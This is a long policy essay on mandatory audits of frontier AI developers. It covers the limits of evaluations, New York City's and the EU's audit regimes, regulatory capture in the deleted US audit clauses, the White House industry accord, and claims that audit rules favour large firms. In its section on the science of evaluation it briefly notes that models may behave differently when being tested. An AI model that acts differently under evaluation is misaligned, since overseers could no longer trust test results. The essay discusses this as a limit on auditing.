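A scientific problem underlies the argument about certificates and licences. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of an AI developer, and that the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Evaluations are good at showing that a model can do something. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a test network, the model clearly has that ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a more skilful evaluator, better tools or a longer run might have succeeded.

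Testing a model's answers also cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with probability *p* each time someone asks for it in a certain way. The chance that it refuses *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 refusals in a row, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million similar requests from real users would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 30,000 refusals in a row.

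Even this calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will use, but attackers have reason to look for requests the evaluator didn't try. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

Even an exact failure rate would not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one, what else they would need, and whether the model's help makes a real difference. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% risk was acceptable, or only 0.01%, but no current evaluation could reliably tell those two risks apart. This is a strong objection to any law that would require auditors to certify such a number, but Illinois doesn't require that.

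A compliance auditor has an easier task. The auditor can check that the company ran the promised tests on the version it released and acted on the results as its framework required, without judging whether the tests were good. But if the framework contains a promise such as "we will not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk", the auditor must either judge the risk, which raises the scientific problem again, or accept the company's word that it was acceptable.

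An audit's quality depends on access as much as method. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. The Illinois Act guarantees access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't expressly mention interviews. A company that wanted a superficial audit could hand over many files and make its staff hard to reach.

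Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team. If he is right, adequacy reviews will remain scarce and expensive for years, because auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as developers do. An audit that checks dates, approvals and test records needs far fewer of these experts.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

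Two earlier laws required audits of algorithms before there was an agreed method for doing them. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city still had to work out the details, and it postponed enforcement twice, until July 2023.

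The rules for Local Law 144 eventually gave auditors an exact formula. To calculate the impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects members of that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and continue to use the tool.

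For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used such a tool.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover only tools that largely determine the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers make that assessment themselves and don't have to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance."

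The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about the tools never reached the department.

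Opponents of SB 315 can fairly cite this as evidence that a mandate may produce very little auditing. It also gives reason to doubt that an auditing profession will develop as soon as a law creates demand. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York audits. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and they found that auditors had difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors.

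But New York's experience gives little support to the idea that settling the method first would have solved the problem. Auditors had a simple formula, and employers still published hardly any reports. The law failed mainly because employers could exempt themselves and the city rarely checked. Illinois has closed much of the first gap by defining its law's scope in terms of computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so a missing audit report should be easy to spot, though it is unclear whether the Attorney General will act on one.

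### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer match for frontier AI because it makes auditors examine how companies manage broad risks to society. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks dozens of duties, ranging from simple ones, such as telling users why a post was removed, to open-ended ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, children or public health.

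The EU also required audits of online platforms before auditors had an agreed method. The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023, but the European Commission adopted its detailed rules on auditing that October, after the first audit period had begun. Auditors had no accepted standard for judging whether a platform had properly assessed its effect on elections.

The platforms still found auditors, and published the first audits in late 2024. The Big Four accounting firms performed most of them. EY, for example, audited Google and Meta. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist company. An auditor must give each platform an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single failed duty makes it negative. Few platforms received a clean report, although the auditors were satisfied with most of the individual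 duties. A platform with a poor result has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that audits are impossible without settled standards. Audit firms accepted the work, developed methods under time pressure and delivered unfavourable findings about some of the world's most powerful companies. The threat of serious penalties probably helped. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. For a company the size of Google, that is many thousands of times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

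The quality of the audits is more open to criticism. The Commission's rules require platforms to give auditors their own benchmarks for judging compliance, and where the law was vague, some auditors relied on the company's interpretation. Critics complained that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing systemic risks, and said little about whether it had identified the right ones. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public most wanted to know about.

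Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) foresaw some of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, published before the first reports came out. They warned that traditional auditing firms would bring their own standard procedures, and that more ambitious ways of examining algorithms might be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines. Opponents of SB 315 can claim some support from this, since an auditor who judges a company by the company's own standard comes close to what NetChoice called theatre. Illinois is exposed to the same problem because its auditors will apply a framework that the developer wrote.

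The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can investigate platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The Commission opened that investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had reported. Illinois's Attorney General can take a developer to court, but the Act gives the office only a redacted copy of the audit report to start from.

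## How industry influence weakens or delays audit requirements

Illinois is unusual in having kept its audit clause. Lawmakers in California and New York wrote similar clauses into three bills in 2024 and 2025, and none became law. Technology companies and their trade associations lobbied against all three bills. That alone doesn't prove regulatory capture, which also requires evidence that the lobbying caused the clauses to fail and that the public was worse off as a result.

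### How a small industry can defeat a large public

The economist George Stigler set out the basic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies can each gain a lot from changing a rule, while millions of people each lose very little.

Suppose deleting an audit requirement would save ten developers $5 million each a year but cost the public $200 million a year in extra accidents. (These numbers are invented.) The public would lose four times what the companies gain, but across 130 million households the loss would be about $1.50 each. Each company would therefore be willing to hire a lobbyist, while almost nobody would read the bill to save $1.50. The companies can also share the cost of a campaign through a trade association, whereas 130 million households would struggle to organise one.

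Most of Stigler's examples were industries that wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the opposite case "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens or removes rules that bind it. This is the kind of capture relevant to a deleted audit clause.

Illinois kept its clause, though Stigler's theory, taken literally, predicts that the state would have deleted it too. People sometimes pay attention even when their personal stake is small, especially after a scandal, and a politician can build a career on championing them. The theory explains why industry starts with an advantage, but not which side will win.

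Companies also hold information that lawmakers need. A legislator who wants to know how long an audit takes, or which records an auditor would have to see, will probably have to ask a developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance get expertise from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt. A company can benefit without lying, by describing the costs of an audit in detail and leaving someone else to work out the benefits.

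Officials may also come to see issues as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and described three ways it happens: people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those they know socially, and those they look up to. An official who admires a company's founder may give the founder's opinion of an audit bill more weight than it deserves, even without a donation or job offer.

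### A standard of proof

These mechanisms are so common that a critic could find one behind almost any decision. Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore proposed a demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should:

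- say what the public interest requires, in a form that opponents could challenge with evidence;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry sought the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have produced it.

A reasonable starting assumption is that the public benefits from yearly compliance audits of the largest developers. The auditor's fee is small for companies of that size, and in the EU's audits of online platforms, auditors delivered unfavourable findings before a settled standard existed. Opponents could cite New York City's hiring law, which produced very few audits, against this assumption, or evidence that a particular audit clause would have given false reassurance.

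If industry arguments changed lawmakers' minds in an open debate, and nobody has shown that the result harmed the public, this is ordinary persuasion. If an audit clause had a real defect and the change fixed it, the industry's objection was sound, even if the industry also stood to profit. If the evidence doesn't show who brought about a change, regulatory capture is unproven, even if the change helped the industry.

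### What interviews and news reports can establish

For the best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

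| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research that then reaches policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing, withholding or selecting what policymakers learn | 9 |
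| Status | Policymakers' deference to people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none, while only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. But most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it was.

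The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any law. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the people accused of influence had no chance to describe it differently. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before any of the American audit clauses existed, so they can suggest where to look for capture but cannot show whether it affected those clauses.

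*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) reports 249 instances of regulatory capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Seven experts drew up a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions of AI regulation news, then looked for them in the articles. The most frequent justification for weaker rules was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

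The share of articles that mentioned lobbying depended heavily on their source. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles (about ten) and 3% of the Reuters articles (about two). Neither figure is a good measure of how common lobbying is, because the forum articles came from a collection chosen for its relevance to regulatory capture, and lobbying often happens in private, where Reuters may not learn of it.

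Deciding what counted as capture was also hard. Two people labelled each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion and discarded labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team might well have reached a different total.

The list of mechanisms is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes disregarding existing laws, which accounts for many of the 249 instances. A company that infringes copyright, for example, hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Neither their articles nor Wei's interviews can show whether a particular audit clause would have survived if industry had stayed out of the debate. Showing that would require following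 individual clauses from one draft to the next.

### What happened to four audit clauses

| Measure | Strongest version of the duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | The legislature passed it; the governor vetoed the whole bill in September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A yearly independent audit, in the text introduced in March 2025 | Lawmakers deleted it before passing the bill in June 2025 |
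| California's SB 53 | A yearly independent audit from 2030, in the text of July 2025 | Lawmakers deleted it in September 2025, shortly before passing the bill |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside assessment of systemic risk before release, in the draft of March 2025 | The final code of July 2025 requires outside model evaluations, with exceptions |

#### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The final version would have given auditors access to unredacted materials and required developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A state agency would have issued binding rules for the audits, which would have addressed NetChoice's later complaint that nobody in Illinois was responsible for setting standards.

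The industry's best-documented success came that summer. In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener listing changes that would win its support. In August, an Assembly committee removed a planned new regulator from the bill, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. These amendments matched much of what Anthropic had asked for. But the audit clause stayed in the bill, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

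Those amendments are an example of ordinary persuasion. Anthropic made its requests in a public letter and gave reasons, so anyone could answer them. Lawmakers accepted some of the requests and kept the audits. A critic could still argue that the weaker enforcement hurt the public, but the bill remained much stricter than any law then in force.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California opposed even the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the audits in his veto message.

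Newsom's point about size has some merit, because computing power is a crude measure of danger and gets cruder as methods improve. That supports covering more models, or adding a test based on what a model can do, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest models unaudited. OpenAI, Google and Meta had openly campaigned for the veto. Proving capture would also require evidence that their campaign decided the matter, and academics and fellow Democrats had urged Newsom to veto the bill too. The veto looks like the result of successful persuasion, helped by an objection that was only partly sound.

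#### The RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act with a requirement for a yearly compliance audit, much like California's. The legislature passed a version without it in June 2025. The bill's successive versions show the deletion but not who asked for it, and lawmakers often drop a clause to win over a colleague or avoid a veto.

The later changes are easier to connect with industry. Companies, investors and trade groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or soften the bill before she signed it that December. She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Lawmakers dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois later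 adopted the same lower limits.

There is good evidence that industry sought weaker penalties and got them. Sparing companies from following two sets of rules is a legitimate reason Hochul could give for matching California's law, but it doesn't explain the lower penalties very well, because a company can follow the same rules in two states and face a larger fine in one of them. The reduced penalties are a plausible example of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which industry influence makes a regulation less useful without making it worthless. Capture has not been proven for the audit clause itself.

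#### SB 53

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, took no position on particular bills, but it concluded that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology and supported third-party assessment. In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require audits starting in 2030. In early September, he and his colleagues removed that requirement, leaving only a duty to disclose any use of outside evaluators.

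This deletion is harder to defend than New York's. Even if AI auditing was immature in 2025, developers and auditors would have had more than four years to prepare, and lawmakers could have postponed the duty again if the profession had failed to develop. The clause mainly required a compliance audit, not certification that a model was safe. The governor's experts had also just explained why outside assessment was useful. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, policy moved away from a reasonable account of the public interest and towards what much of the industry wanted.

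There is less evidence about who caused the change. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have weakened the whole bill, but the request did not single out the audits. Wiener's previous bill had been vetoed, so he also had good reason to remove anything that might lead to another veto. If he dropped the clause because he expected companies to lobby the governor against it, industry influenced the outcome without having to ask. That would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary compromise, so regulatory capture is possible here but unproven.

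The events in Illinois show that the deletion was not politically inevitable. Less than a year later, lawmakers there passed a similar duty with an earlier start date, and OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely. The Act's code of practice explains one way to comply, and companies choose whether to sign it. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants.

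The March 2025 draft asked signatories to obtain independent outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release. The final version asks only for the outside model evaluations. This weakens the requirement, because model evaluations cover only part of the risk. The final version also exempts signatories if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories who found none must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

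Google criticised the drafts' provisions on third-party testing in early 2025, and Meta called the code unworkable and refused to sign. Campaign groups complained that the largest developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Birhane and colleagues say in passing that each new draft weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional. But the duty to use outside evaluators survived, and the final code also calls for signatories to give independent researchers free access to their models after release and a safe harbour for good-faith testing.

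The companies also had a sound legal objection. The AI Act requires evaluations but lets developers conduct them internally or externally, as appropriate, so a code that always required outside evaluators would have gone further than the law it was meant to explain. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is also a sensible answer to the problem NetChoice later raised in Illinois, and it is better than no duty at all. The exception for similar models is easier to abuse because the developer makes the comparison itself. Overall, this looks like partly justified persuasion. Of the four measures, the code is the only one whose outside check took effect.

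Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture refers to policy that industry directs "consistently or repeatedly", so the pattern matters as well as each case. Three American audit clauses disappeared in less than a year, each from a bill that much of the industry opposed. Chance is a poor explanation for this, but evidence linking the two deletions to industry pressure is still missing. Letters to the governors' offices and bill sponsors, or testimony from the staff who negotiated the amendments, could provide it.

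### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that AI companies have many opportunities to influence policy. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total included issues such as children's safety and taxes. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, much more than the year before. Industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

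Leading the Future, a group of political action committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework for AI over separate state laws. Brockman and his wife also gave a combined $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with President Trump, according to Federal Election Commission records reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

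AI companies fund both sides of the debate over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Any claim that "the industry" is buying weaker rules therefore has to identify the companies involved. The filings list recipients and amounts but rarely specific legal provisions, so they can't show that anybody paid to have an audit requirement deleted.

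Well-funded lobbying can also fail. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The ban would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing for it. But state officials of both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI imitations fought the ban, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

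Stigler's theory does not easily explain this result. The ban affected so many groups that already had organisations and lobbyists that the opposition was no longer scattered. An audit clause has no such defenders, because musicians and parents won't lobby senators over who inspects a developer's test logs. This may be why the industry lost on the broad ban but did better on the narrow clauses.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state regulation, but a president can't repeal state laws, and Illinois passed its audit requirement months later.

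### The White House accord

By September 2026, several chief executives were asking for more regulation than politicians in Washington wanted to impose. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described how the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political intransigence. Senators had been working on a bill, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that a version of it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

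Those talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said the two sides did not yet agree on the bill.

Later that day, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed the accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch. According to Mascellino, the two-page document tells companies that train and deploy frontier models to have:

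- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors.

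The accord doesn't define who counts as independent. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it has no penalties. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. When one reporter asked why he trusted the executives to do so, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His answer is close to what Kwak meant by deference to status, although a single remark is weak evidence of how an administration makes decisions.

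#### The bill that Cruz blocked

That same day, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

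Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", said that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Some of this is reasonable, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and a board that can set binding technical standards for an industry deserves more debate than a request on the Senate floor allows. But Cruz's demand about state laws concerned a separate aim he had pursued for at least two years and did not identify a fault in the testing rules.

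Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. That is a fair question about the companies' motives, but a claim of capture also needs evidence of what they did. Cruz might have objected regardless of what the companies wanted. His objection also wasn't simply the party line, since another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before release in an article published that day.

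#### Whether the accord shows capture

The companies clearly helped to shape the accord. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described it as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", according to Roll Call, and offered no legislation to go with it. If the alternative was Warner's bill, the public got much less than it might have. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

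But the bipartisan talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so the sequence of events doesn't support the idea that it killed a mandatory law. The administration already opposed new rules, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected calls for regulation from some of the same people who came to lunch. Since the government was refusing what Anthropic had asked for, it is difficult to argue that Anthropic had captured it.

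Other companies may have wanted what they got, and years of donations and friendly meetings may have helped to form the administration's outlook. This would be the cultural capture that Kwak described, and it is plausible. But a government that sincerely dislikes regulation would have acted the same way. The accord therefore doesn't help to distinguish the two explanations, and capture is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

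Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord had no dates for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

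These dates make the promise easier to check, and six companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It will also have to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for settling the audit standards. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, whereas Illinois will require companies to publish audit findings.

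The accord could still weaken compulsory audits if Congress treats it as a substitute for them. Cruz has said that any committee action on his bill would have to come between the November elections and the new Congress in January. If a federal law overrides state rules and relies on the accord for outside checks, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. The amendments to Cruz's bill that each of the six companies supports or opposes would be much better evidence of capture than its signature on the accord.

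## The charge that audit rules protect the largest firms

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for mandatory audits. Critics call this regulatory capture of the kind Stigler described, in which leading firms ask for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Who makes the charge

The charge that audit rules protect the largest firms comes most often from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

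Sacks made the charge more precisely on 30 November 2026, after Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. He replied that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs whose product is a single model family. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also quote him as saying that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. A lab with one model family can spread the cost of an audit over all its customers, but a small firm that builds a separate model for each of its forty clients might need forty audits.

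Supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, also worry that voluntary standards will become compulsory and put those models at a disadvantage. Sacks, who expects this, has called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. The problem is partly technical, because a closed developer can switch off a model that a regulator orders withdrawn, but an open-weight developer can't recall files that people have already copied. Applying the same rule to both could therefore make the open-weight business model unworkable.

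Some critics share the suspicion but want stricter regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Sacks is open to some audits. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and told both companies to stop asking for exemptions in return for making their products safe. But he also said that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He objects more to official approval before release. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI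 czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability. So the disagreement is mainly about which companies audits should cover and whether a bad result should let the government block a model.

### How a firm can gain from a cost it has to pay

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its competitors more, they may raise their prices or sell less, which lets the company charge more. It profits if its price rises by more than its own cost per customer. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first.

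Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the developer.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Audit as share of revenue | Audit as share of profit, at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 250% |
| $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If every customer pays $1,000 a year, the largest firm has 50 million customers and the middle one has 500,000. A $5 million audit then costs the largest firm 10 cents per customer and the middle one $10. If the middle firm raised its price by $10 to cover the audit, the largest firm could raise its own by $1 and still be $9 cheaper. That increase would bring the largest firm an extra $50 million, ten times what its audit cost.

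But the middle firm might not raise its price. A fixed fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a firm that was already charging the most profitable price has no reason to change it. The middle firm would earn $45 million instead of $50 million. The largest firm gains from a fixed fee mainly when the fee drives competitors out of business or stops new ones from starting. Here the fee would drive out the $20 million firm but probably not the $500 million one. Whether an audit rule protects the largest firms therefore depends heavily on whether it covers very small developers.

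Beyond its fee, an audit can also delay a model's release. Sacks has warned of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a startup with a few months' cash could fail while it waited. A leading developer can survive the wait, but it has more to lose from delays, leaks and lawsuits, which is one reason some large firms resist audits they could easily afford.

The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also published in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for them in public.

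In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI startups, so he too has a commercial interest in the debate. The comparison is a little awkward because Amodei and Altman are chief executives who make the moral argument themselves. Yandle's account explains why some rules attract support, but not whether they are good. For example, a ban on Sunday liquor sales could have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers liked it.

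### Privacy law and company accounts

Two well-studied laws show that compliance can favour large firms, although in each case the effect depended on details of the law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so a standard measure of concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook, which gained relative to the rest.

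The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study also measures something slightly different from Sacks's fixed costs. The small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, probably in part because a website could be liable for what its vendors did with personal data. Similarly, even if the law exempted small AI developers from audits, a cautious business customer might prefer an audited model from a large company to an unaudited one from a startup. Small developers would then benefit if they could voluntarily buy a cheap, recognised audit.

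The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is a closer comparison because it requires outside checks. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to report on those controls. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that companies worth up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

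That gap is only partly due to the law, since small companies have always paid proportionately more for audits. Peter Iliev isolated the law's effect in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) by comparing small companies on either side of a cut-off. Those whose outside shareholders held more than $75 million of stock had to comply from 2004, while slightly smaller ones could wait. Compliance nearly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that the audits had some of the intended effect, but overall it reduced the market value of small companies.

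Regulators simplified the audits in 2007, and a Securities and Exchange Commission survey found that the average yearly cost of complying with Section 404 fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the cut-off from the outside check, though managers still had to make their own assessment.

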